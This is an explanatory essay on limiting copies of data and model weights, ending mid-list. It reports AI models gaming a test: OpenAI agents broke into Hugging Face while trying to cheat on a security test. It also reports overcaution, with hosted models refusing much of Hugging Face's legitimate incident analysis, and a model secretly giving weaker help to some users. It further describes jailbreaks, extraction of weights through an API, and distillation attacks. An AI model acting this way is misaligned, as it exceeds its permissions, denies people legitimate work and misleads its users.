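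Blocking works only on visitors that the server recognises. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which ten automated visitors tried 21,491 sites, and all ten got through on 65.3% of them. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, ran the test. It measured how many sites had working defences, not how good the best defences are. But even good defences have trouble keeping bots out. Toshit Panigrahi, the head of TollBit, told Digiday that most sites can bear the cost and delay of only one security provider, whereas an AI company can switch between dozens of scraping tools.

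Agents that use an ordinary browser are even harder to recognize. Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that runs a browser on a rented cloud machine, made 29.1 million requests to the sites that DataDome watches in its first 12 days of full availability. Help Net Security notes that controls based on bot names miss agents that don't use those names. TollBit wants the law to require every automated visitor to identify itself. This would help with companies that obey the law but would do little about scrapers that already hide their identity.

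A publisher could require every reader to log in, which would stop most casual copying, but newspapers generally want strangers to read them. Even ordinary blocking seems to reduce readership. A study by Zhao and Berman, of Rutgers and Wharton, which OpenMined cites, found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human traffic. The 14% is the better measure of the damage, because total traffic includes the bots the publishers were trying to block. One plausible explanation is that people find articles through AI services, so a publisher who disappears from those services loses some readers.

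The hospital doesn't have this problem because nobody needs to find its scans by chance. It can keep them off the web entirely without losing anything.

### Charging for a copy

Instead of refusing a crawler, a publisher can charge it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* announced a trial of this in July 2025. It works as follows:

1. The publisher sets a flat price for each request.
2. The operator of a crawler registers it with Cloudflare, so that Cloudflare can verify who is asking and who will pay. Each request can include the highest price the operator will accept.
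3. If that maximum covers the publisher's price, Cloudflare sends the page and charges the publisher's price, even if the operator offered more.
4. Otherwise the server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The operator can then pay or leave.

Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* gives an example charge of one cent. TollBit runs a similar paywall, and publishers redirect unwelcome bots to it. Both depend on the blocking described above, since the operator of a crawler that can pass as a human reader has no reason to pay.

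Large publishers negotiate their own terms. OpenMined, citing press reports, says News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, has a five-year deal with OpenAI worth $250 million, or $50 million a year, and the *Financial Times* gets an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. OpenAI had signed almost 40 such agreements with publishers by the time of TollBit's 2025 report.

Some publishers also hoped that licensing deals would bring them readers. Digiday reports that on sites with such deals, the share of AI users who clicked through to the publisher fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth. That is still about five times the average of 0.27% across AI tools.

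None of these arrangements solves the copy problem, because the buyer receives the same readable copy that a scraper would have taken and can do the same things with it.

An experiment by TollBit shows how many uses one download can serve. TollBit built web pages that displayed a code of jumbled letters, which changed every second, and asked several chatbots, from different accounts, for the latest code. The code in each answer showed when the AI company had fetched its copy of the page. ChatGPT gave every user the same code for about 30 minutes before it fetched the page again. Claude was still giving the original code when the test ended after 16 days. A publisher paid per crawl would have earned one fee from Claude in those 16 days, however many people had asked. At one cent per crawl, a page that is crawled once and used to answer 1,000 questions earns a thousandth of a cent per answer.

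TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is changing its payment model so that publishers earn money based on how often AI services use their work rather than how often crawlers fetch it. That would be fairer, but the uses happen on the AI company's machines, so the publisher has to trust the company's count unless the company lets an outsider watch.

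OpenMined, which promotes attribution-based control as the alternative, adds that each licence gives the AI company more bargaining power over the next publisher, because better articles make a better model. This seems plausible for small publishers, though a newspaper offered $50 million a year might reasonably accept.

Charging for the scans can earn the hospital income, but it does little to protect them. If the hospital sells them to ten companies, each with a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak each year is 9.6%. A high price might limit the number of buyers, but the hospital could also do that by refusing to sell.

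### Restricting who can read the weights

A developer that keeps its model weights private still has many copies of them. It may run the model in several data centres, and engineers need access to the machines. The security risk depends on how many people and programs can read the weights, since each of them could leak the weights or let a thief in.

Suppose 200 employees can read the weights and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them, on purpose or by mistake. By the same formula as before, the developer faces an 18.1% risk of a leak each year. Cutting the number of employees with access to 20 lowers the risk to 2%. Most employees lose little, because they can still use the model without being able to read the weights.

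The best-known scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It has five security levels, defined by the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets and spend little on each one.
3. Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as dishonest employees.
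4. The routine operations of the world's leading cyber powers.
5. The same countries' highest-priority operations, with enormous budgets and years to spend.

The levels are defined by results, so a developer can claim level 3 only if it can stop a criminal syndicate, whatever products it has bought. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because a developer that has had no thefts may be secure or may just not have attracted a serious attempt.

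Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. They did not think any developer could reach the fifth level quickly, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from a government. Known methods could therefore give a company a lot of protection against ordinary criminals, but not against a determined foreign intelligence service.

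When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described some of its measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. It had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state. One required two people to authorise any access to the weights, so a dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them.

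### Capping outgoing traffic

Anthropic also announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, an unusual measure that relies on the large size of the file. It called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until an intruder would find it very hard to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

The time it takes to move a file of $S$ bytes over a connection limited to $c$ bits per second is

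$$t=\frac{8S}{c}$$

because each byte has eight bits. Our developer's model takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second it would take about 22 hours to leave the building, and at 1 megabit per second about 93 days.

A bandwidth cap only delays theft, so it has to be paired with monitoring that can detect and stop an intruder before the copy is complete. For a 1 TB file, the cap has to be below about 13 megabits per second if the security team usually needs a week to notice an intruder and shut the connection, or below about 3 if it needs a month. The cap has to apply to the total traffic across every route out of the system, because using two connections at 1 megabit per second each would halve the time needed to copy the file.

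A cap on outbound data also limits what the developer can send its customers. Suppose its service sends out a million tokens per second, at four bytes each. That is 4 megabytes (32 megabits) per second of legitimate traffic, and at that rate sending a terabyte takes just under three days. A cap low enough to stretch that to the week the security team needs would cut off more than half of the service.

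A cap therefore protects weights well only where legitimate traffic is small, such as in a research system with a few dozen users and no public customers. The developer can also send customers' answers through a gateway that handles only text and put a very low cap on all other traffic, but it then has to guard the gateway too. Anthropic said that setting up the caps had forced it to understand how data flows out of its systems, which may be almost as useful as the caps.

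The time needed to copy a model out under a cap depends on the model's size as much as on the permitted speed. If the developer stores its parameters at 4 bits each instead of 8, the file is half as big and takes half as long to copy. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 10 GB at 8 bits each, and could be copied out in about 22 hours even at 1 megabit per second. A cap therefore gives the most protection to the largest models, which are usually the ones developers most want to protect.

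Caps suit the hospital less well, although its scans also take up 1 TB, because even a partial copy does harm. A tenth of the scans exposes 1,000 patients, whereas a tenth of a model's weights is nearly useless to a thief. At 1 megabit per second, a single 100 MB scan takes about 13 minutes to leave, and by then that patient has suffered the full loss. A cap can't protect every patient, but it is still worth having because it would limit how many are affected before somebody notices.

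Caps also apply only to networks. They don't stop an employee from carrying out a disk or a customer from trying to copy the model's abilities through its answers, and they no longer apply once the developer decides to publish the model.

### Gated and staged release

Developers have other options between keeping the weights private and giving them to everyone. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places these options on a spectrum and draws the important boundary where the public can download the weights, because the developer then loses the controls a host has.

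A *gated release* gives the weights only to people whom the developer approves. A well-known example is LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Within weeks, hobbyists had the smaller versions running on laptops.

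Meta had controlled access in much the same way as UK Biobank. Judging by the leak-probability formula, this was fragile because it relied on every approved person not to share the file. Many people wanted LLaMA, and sharing it would harm nobody personally, so an assumed annual risk of 1% per researcher would have been far too low. The licence remained in force, but Meta now had to enforce it against strangers who had never signed it.

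Meta also required users to fill in a form with their details and accept a licence before downloading later Llama models. The licence allowed people to pass the weights on, and some reposted them where no form was needed. A developer can learn who some of its users are from such a form, but the form does little to limit the number of copies.

A *staged release* widens access step by step, and the developer can stop between steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Because the model had skills that could also be used for harm, security partners vetted by Z.AI first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access by letting users reach the model over a network, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework,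 so this is partly the company's own favorable account of its conduct.

The order of the release steps matters more than their number. A developer that wants to keep the option of stopping should let people use the model in settings it controls before it hands out any copies. In the early stages of GLM-5.3, the partners worked in settings that the company controlled. Meta, by contrast, started by handing out copies of LLaMA, so it had no later chance to stop.

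Tse and colleagues sort models into zones by risk. A developer can openly release a green-zone model right away if the risk remains acceptable even after its safeguards are removed. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by hosting the model while evaluating whether to publish it. The developer should not release a red-zone model. If a developer discovers after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the developer can only ask others to help limit the damage.

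They also argue that the threshold for danger should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because a release reaches every kind of user at once, including the few who can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

A staged release delays the first uncontrolled copy but doesn't reduce the final number of copies. The delay makes the public safer only if testers use it to find a problem serious enough to cancel the release, or if software companies with early access use it to fix the flaws that the model can find.

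The delay is also less useful when other developers publish similar models. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trailed the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that still holds, and a frontier developer keeps its weights private for two years, another developer will probably have released a model with similar abilities by then. Zhang also describes tests that OpenAI ran before it published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory work in biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would have meant one fewer capable model in circulation, but the others would still have been available.

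If the hospital limits the number of copies of its 10,000 scans, the limit holds as long as the recipients are careful, because no other hospital can publish the same scans. The developer can limit copies of its own weights, but it cannot stop a rival from training an equally capable model and giving it away.

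## Hosting a model instead of handing over its weights

A developer can let people use its model through hosted access without giving them copies of the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which gave this approach its name, starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can read and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, while hosting lets them use the tool in the ways the host allows without giving them the information.

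Shevlane thinks a developer can't get the same control as hosting gives by publishing a model with something left out, because people then either can't use it at all or can use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Users found a substitute for that code online and could then use the model without restriction.

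### What the host can check

Shevlane divides a host's controls into two groups. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model or building their own version, since either would free them from the use controls. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers largely prevents both.

In the model with a switch for each source, the insurer could get past the hospital's switch by typing "radiologist". A host can prevent this by identifying the sender from their account rather than from the request, provided it verified who opened the account. It can also cap the number of requests per account, keep records, close the accounts of users who break the rules, and fix a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. Toh and Jain add that a host can retire a model.

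OpenAI's service for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an early example. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could also hold companies to what they had promised to build. For example, a company offering a chatbot for mathematics questions could put each question into a template with examples of the model declining to discuss anything else. If the company later dropped the template, OpenAI could in principle see the change in the requests.

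Customers can't delete checks that run on the developer's machines, but the developer still has to infer a customer's purpose from the request. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same from an attacker as from the programmer who has to fix it. Users also look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no provider can resist all of them at present. For Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate successful jailbreaks.

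### From a chat window to the inside of the model

A chat window gives the user the least access. An *application programming interface* (API) lets a customer's own programs send requests, which makes the model far more useful but also easy to query a million times. Some hosts go further and let customers fine-tune a model. Shevlane suggests that the host could vet each proposed modification before making it.

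Safety researchers may want to study what the different parts inside a model do. Shevlane describes two ways to allow this. A researcher can send the developer an analysis program, which the developer runs on the model and returns the results. Or the developer can give deeper access to researchers it trusts, who promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. The first way is safer for the weights, but it is slow for a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. Hosting of any kind also costs money, and Shevlane proposes a shared platform for university labs and others that can't afford to run their own.

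He left open how much a host can reveal before it gives away too much. Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors partly answered this in 2024. Some commercial services at the time returned both text and numerical scores for the tokens the model might have produced next. A model's last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so the scores carry information about that layer. Carlini and his co-authors used them to recover essentially the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services returned.

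The last layer is a small part of a large model. If our developer's model chooses among 100,000 tokens and works with 10,000 internal numbers, its last layer has a billion parameters, or 0.1% of its trillion. The experiment showed that actual weights can leak through an API, but someone who wants the whole model's abilities has a more practical way to get them.

### Training a new model on the answers

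In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard technique, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same with a model it can only reach over a network, although most hosts forbid this. The competitor collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, saves the teacher's answers, and trains its student to reproduce them. For one prompt $x$, training lowers the quantity

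$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds 2.3 to the total when the student gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.5 once that probability rises to 60%. Developers train language models on ordinary text in the same way, but here the teacher wrote the text.

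The student never receives the teacher's weights. It learns different weights that produce similar answers, and it can be much smaller than the teacher. It learns more from a worked solution than from the final answer alone, because a solution to a mathematics problem may contain hundreds of tokens to imitate and the answer only one or two. This makes the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, often called its *chain of thought*, especially valuable to someone distilling the model.

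### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' abilities in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train another model by rewarding its good attempts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

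Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter from OpenAI to a committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI claimed that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting chains of thought and now combined several steps: generating data, cleaning it on a large scale and training models to prefer the better answers.

The largest reported campaign came later. According to Lawfare, Anthropic sent US lawmakers a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so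 the totals can't be added.

The American government supports the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claims that they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

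None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. China has since rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Still, Anthropic described specific evidence, such as shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Distillation is also so cheap that it would be surprising if nobody had tried it. The claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distillation is much harder to support, because a count of exchanges doesn't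 measure how much a student model learned from them.

Distillation also runs from China to America. Tom's Hardware cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among other models to generate early training data for its own. Computer Weekly points out that many people accuse the American developers themselves of training on other people's work without permission.

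### What the student keeps

A test that DeepSeek published in January 2025 gives an idea of how much ability distillation can transfer. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own larger model, R1, which has 671 billion. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. The same small model scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. On graduate-level science questions, the gap between the distilled model and R1 was somewhat wider, at 62.1% to 71.5%.

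If 800,000 examples can do this, the 16 million exchanges reported in February were plenty, even if the distillers threw most of them away. But they were too few to train a model from scratch. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers come to 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. A distiller still needs a model that has learned language and general knowledge from a huge amount of other text, and the chips to train it. Distillation saves some of the expensive later work of turning that model into a good programmer or mathematician.

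Anthropic claims that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but it doesn't report a measurement. The claim is plausible because a student imitates whatever is in its training data, and someone who wants a model that programs better has little reason to include the teacher's refusals to help build weapons. The host's other safeguards, such as account checks and separate programs that screen requests, aren't part of the model's answers, so the student can't learn them. The student's developer could add new safeguards, but if it then publishes the weights, as several of the accused companies do with their models, anyone can remove those safeguards.

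### Defences and what they cost honest users

The simplest defence is a limit on requests per account. A distiller gets around it by opening more accounts. To collect $N$ answers in $T$ days under a limit of $q$ requests a day, it needs

$$\frac{N}{qT}$$

accounts, so halving the limit only doubles the number of accounts. In the campaign of April to June, Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges came to about 26 per account per day. Many programmers send that many before lunch, and a host that set its limit lower would lose them as customers. The peak in the later count was far more conspicuous, at roughly 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

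Hosts therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic describes accounts that share payment methods and synchronise their timing, and variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times, each harmless by itself. The agencies suggest watching for accounts that never go idle and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limit. Distillers respond by buying access through resellers. Anthropic found one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some distillers buy records of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. The host is unlikely to notice this, because the requests came from ordinary customers.

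Even a good detector will flag many honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a host has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95% of the distillers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so 91% of the flagged accounts are innocent. If the host cuts the error rate for honest accounts to 0.01% by flagging only accounts that act together, the innocent share falls to about 10%. Stricter identity checks also help, but they burden particular groups. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these routes most often.

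Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning and return only the answer, or to let the model reason less. This removes the best training material, but it also makes it harder for a radiologist to see why the model identified a shadow as a tumour. The defence is also imperfect, since DeepSeek's prompts allegedly got Claude to reconstruct reasoning after the fact.

The host can also alter the answers. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that hosts vary their responses to suspected distillers, reach correct conclusions by different routes, make the style inconsistent, or switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so. A host can also watermark its answers, which makes a model trained on them easier to recognise later but doesn't prevent the training. Giving an honest customer worse answers by mistake can do more harm than closing their account, because a customer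 whose account is closed can complain or go elsewhere, but one who doesn't know the answers are worse may rely on them.

Anthropic tried both open and hidden versions of this defence with Fable 5. When its screening programs detected a request related to distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user, according to the launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. For people developing frontier language models, Fable 5 deliberately gave less effective help, and Anthropic wrote in its documentation, quoted by Silicon Canals, that users would not see this safeguard. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't, and Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

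The case for secrecy is that distillers who are warned will switch accounts. But the agencies report that distillers run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. Most ordinary customers don't, so they may be fooled for longer than the distillers are. Disclosed countermeasures have also caused trouble for independent testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

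### What the user hands over

Hosting lets the developer keep its weights private, but customers have to send it their data. If the hospital wants a hosted model to look for tumours in its scans, it has to send them to the developer, which then holds readable medical data. Monitoring for misuse makes this worse, since the developer has to be able to read requests and keep them for a while. Some of the organisations that tested Fable 5 withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day rule. Secure enclaves can hide a customer's data from the host, but then the host can't monitor requests unless it puts the monitoring inside the enclave. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model avoids the problem because the scans never leave its computers.

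The customer also depends on the host's continued permission, and the host may not be free to give it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic protested that the government had only shown it a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known flaws. Fable 5 came back about two and a half weeks later, after the government lifted the controls. A host would want to be able to revoke access to a dangerous model this way, but a hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight without having done anything wrong. Shevlane responds to the worry that hosting concentrates power by proposing that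 governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, but in this case the cutoff followed a government order.

A month later, safeguards on hosted models hindered the response to a security breach. AI agents broke into part of the model-sharing site Hugging Face over a weekend in July. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own models, which had been looking for a way to cheat on a security test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done. They first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. In a later report, Hugging Face identified the models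 as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. AI agents read the log, so the staff finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. Hugging Face had the engineers and hardware to do this at short notice, but most hospitals don't have them. It also needed someone to have published a good enough model. Z.AI, which published this one, is one of the six companies that the American agencies accuse of distilling models like the ones that refused.

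## Bringing the computation to the data

A hospital that uses a hosted model has to send its scans to the developer. Alternatively, the hospital can keep the scans, and the developer can send a program that analyses them and returns only the result. This is a *mediated information flow*, in which the recipient gets an agreed answer computed from the data but not the data itself. If that answer is a single accuracy score, an insurer could do very little with it.

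### The five components in a hospital

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five components. For the hospital and the developer, they come to this:

- **Input privacy.** The developer's program can process the scans without the developer seeing them.
- **Output privacy.** Nobody can work backwards from the answer to an individual patient.
- **Input verification.** The developer can check that the scans are what the hospital claims, for example that nobody has already used them in another experiment.
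- **Output verification.** The developer can check that the hospital ran the program it received and didn't take a shortcut or make a mistake.
- **Flow governance.** Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that nobody can change the arrangement alone. The hospital might need the consent of an ethics committee and a patients' group before it permits a new use.

A system can easily have input privacy without output privacy. Suppose the scans are stored on a computer that nobody can look into. If the developer can run any query on that computer, they can request scan number 1 and receive a copy of it.

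Privacy also makes verification harder, because a developer that can't look at the scans won't notice if half of them are duplicates. Cryptography can ease this conflict by letting the hospital prove, for example, that a scanner digitally signed every image, without showing any of them. Trask and colleagues add that many arrangements don't need all five components. A hospital that only wants its own scans analysed has no reason to lie about them, so the developer doesn't need to verify them.

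### Supervised research environments

The least technical method is to let analysts work on a computer system that the data owner supervises. They run their programs there on the real data, and somebody checks the results before any leave the system.

OpenSAFELY, which British researchers built in 2020 to study Covid-19, works this way with the records of English family doctors. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them. A researcher writes a program, tests it on invented patients and submits it. OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records and keeps a public log of these runs. Researchers normally blank out counts of seven or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five, so three hospitals with 12, 7 and 20 cases would appear as 10, a blank and 20. Trained checkers inspect the results before release. OpenSAFELY's first large study, published in *Nature* in 2020,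 covered more than 17 million adults.

The researcher sees only results, and patients have to trust whoever runs the system and checks the output. Checking works well for a table of 20 numbers but much less well for a file with millions.

OpenMined builds software for the same purpose. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which an analyst writes ordinary-looking code, but each variable only points to data on the owner's machine. The operations run there, and the results stay there until the owner approves their release, by hand or through an automatic policy. The method can protect models as well as data. Bluemke and colleagues (2023) describe a project, backed by the American, French and New Zealand governments, to let outside researchers use this software to audit recommendation systems at Twitter and Microsoft without receiving copies. The project had not yet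 produced results when they wrote.

*Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2024) proposes a similar intermediary for personal data on a phone. At present, a weather app sends the phone's location to the app's owner, who can also sell it to advertisers. With a *data escrow*, the app's developer supplies code that requests the location and code that uses it to fetch the forecast. If the user agrees, the escrow runs both and gives the app only the forecast.

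Zhu and Castro Fernandez built a version for Apple devices and rewrote the data-handling parts of ten open-source apps to use it. They could rewrite most of the data flows, and the apps ran almost as fast as before. Users no longer have to trust every app, but they must trust the escrow's provider, which could be Apple in this design. The system doesn't yet fully support programs that a company wants to keep secret or computations that combine several people's data, and a tumour detector trained on 10,000 patients could involve both.

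### UK Biobank's platform and its missing checkpoint

UK Biobank had a research environment when its data went on sale in April 2026. Its Oversight Committee explained in a June report (UK Biobank, 2026) why the environment didn't prevent the sale.

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data and promised to delete them at the end of their projects. In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform, mainly because genome sequences were too big to download. In mid-2024 it made the platform compulsory for nearly all new projects and marked its own files there as non-downloadable. But researchers have to download their results to publish them, and UK Biobank had no check on whether those files contained participants' records. It relied only on its rules and a training course to stop researchers from taking records out this way.

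The committee did not share the minister's view that the downloads were legitimate. It believed the people responsible had modified the data on the platform before exporting it. In one case, a postgraduate researcher who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another, a temporary employee had done the same. The committee couldn't fully explain the remaining case, and it had little chance to verify what the institutions told it.

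An anonymous email alerted UK Biobank to the first listing. Its own monitoring had detected none of the listings, and it started reviewing the platform's old activity logs only afterwards. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight has to continue after a researcher gets access, and that logs need to be tied to institutions that are accountable for what their people do.

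The platform lacked an *airlock*, a checkpoint that every outgoing file has to pass. One privacy expert called the arrangement an extraordinary failure, according to tportal's *Zdravstveni podaci pola milijuna Britanaca ponuđeni na prodaju na kineskoj Alibabi*. UK Biobank knew about the gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and the health service not to put family doctors' records on the platform until the platform had output checks, and it has since repeated that promise. But it had left the data already on the platform without such checks.

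UK Biobank estimated that a manual airlock would need more than 80 full-time staff, so it had been planning an automated one, due in early 2027. After the listings it closed the platform altogether, locking out more than 20,000 researchers, some of whom complained that their thesis deadlines were at risk. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists manual checks, 15-minute timeouts and two-factor login among the new precautions. Two-factor login should stop people from secretly using a colleague's password, but a willing colleague can still pass on the code. Access was still returning in stages when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* invited researchers to a session on what they may take off the platform.

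The airlock does not control older copies. Around 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the change, and around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. About 200 hold exemptions from the newer rule. The exemptions began when imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and our hospital would probably hear the same complaint about its scans.

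### Federated learning

A research environment usually puts all the data in one place. In *federated learning*, several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its scans at home:

1. A coordinator, here the developer, sends the current model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own scans.
3. Each sends back its changed weights, or just the changes.
4. The coordinator averages them and starts the next round.

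The average usually gives more weight to hospitals with more data. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ scans and ends the round with weights $w_k$, the new model is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Suppose our hospital has 10,000 scans and two others have 5,000 each. After a round of training, one weight is 0.40 at our hospital and 0.48 and 0.36 at the other two. Its new value is half of 0.40 plus a quarter of 0.48 and a quarter of 0.36, or 0.41.

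The developer never receives a scan, but it does see the updates, which can reveal a lot about the scans. Take a simple model that multiplies each pixel $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds a constant $b$. If the hospital trains it on a single scan, the changes in $w_j$ and $b$ are proportional to $\delta x_j$ and $\delta$, where $\delta$ measures the model's error. Dividing the first change by the second gives $x_j$, the exact brightness of the pixel. For example, if $w_j$ changes by 0.012 and $b$ by 0.020, the pixel's brightness is 0.6. Training on many scans at once makes this harder because each update combines them, but Ligeng Zhu and his co-authors showed in 2019 that they could reconstruct images from the updates of real neural networks when each update used only a few images.

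The developer's training program is another risk, because it runs next to the scans and legitimately sends out millions of numbers. A malicious program could hide pixels from the scans among them. This is Lampson's confinement problem again, with a very wide channel for leaks. The developer also faces a risk, since a hospital can send false updates and spoil the shared model.

The burden is mostly communication and hardware. A tumour detector with 100 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 400 MB, so 100 rounds would move a manageable 80 GB in and out of each hospital. Our developer's trillion-parameter model would take 1 TB in each direction every round, and each hospital would need a large cluster of accelerators. Each hospital would also receive a readable copy of the weights. Ordinary federated learning therefore protects the hospital's data by releasing the developer's model,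 and a developer that has decided to host its model is unlikely to agree to that.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A *secure enclave* can protect both sides, because it encrypts its memory and so hides the program's work even from the machine's operator. The hospital needs to know that the right program is in there before it sends anything, and *attestation* provides the evidence:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and vouches for the matching public key.
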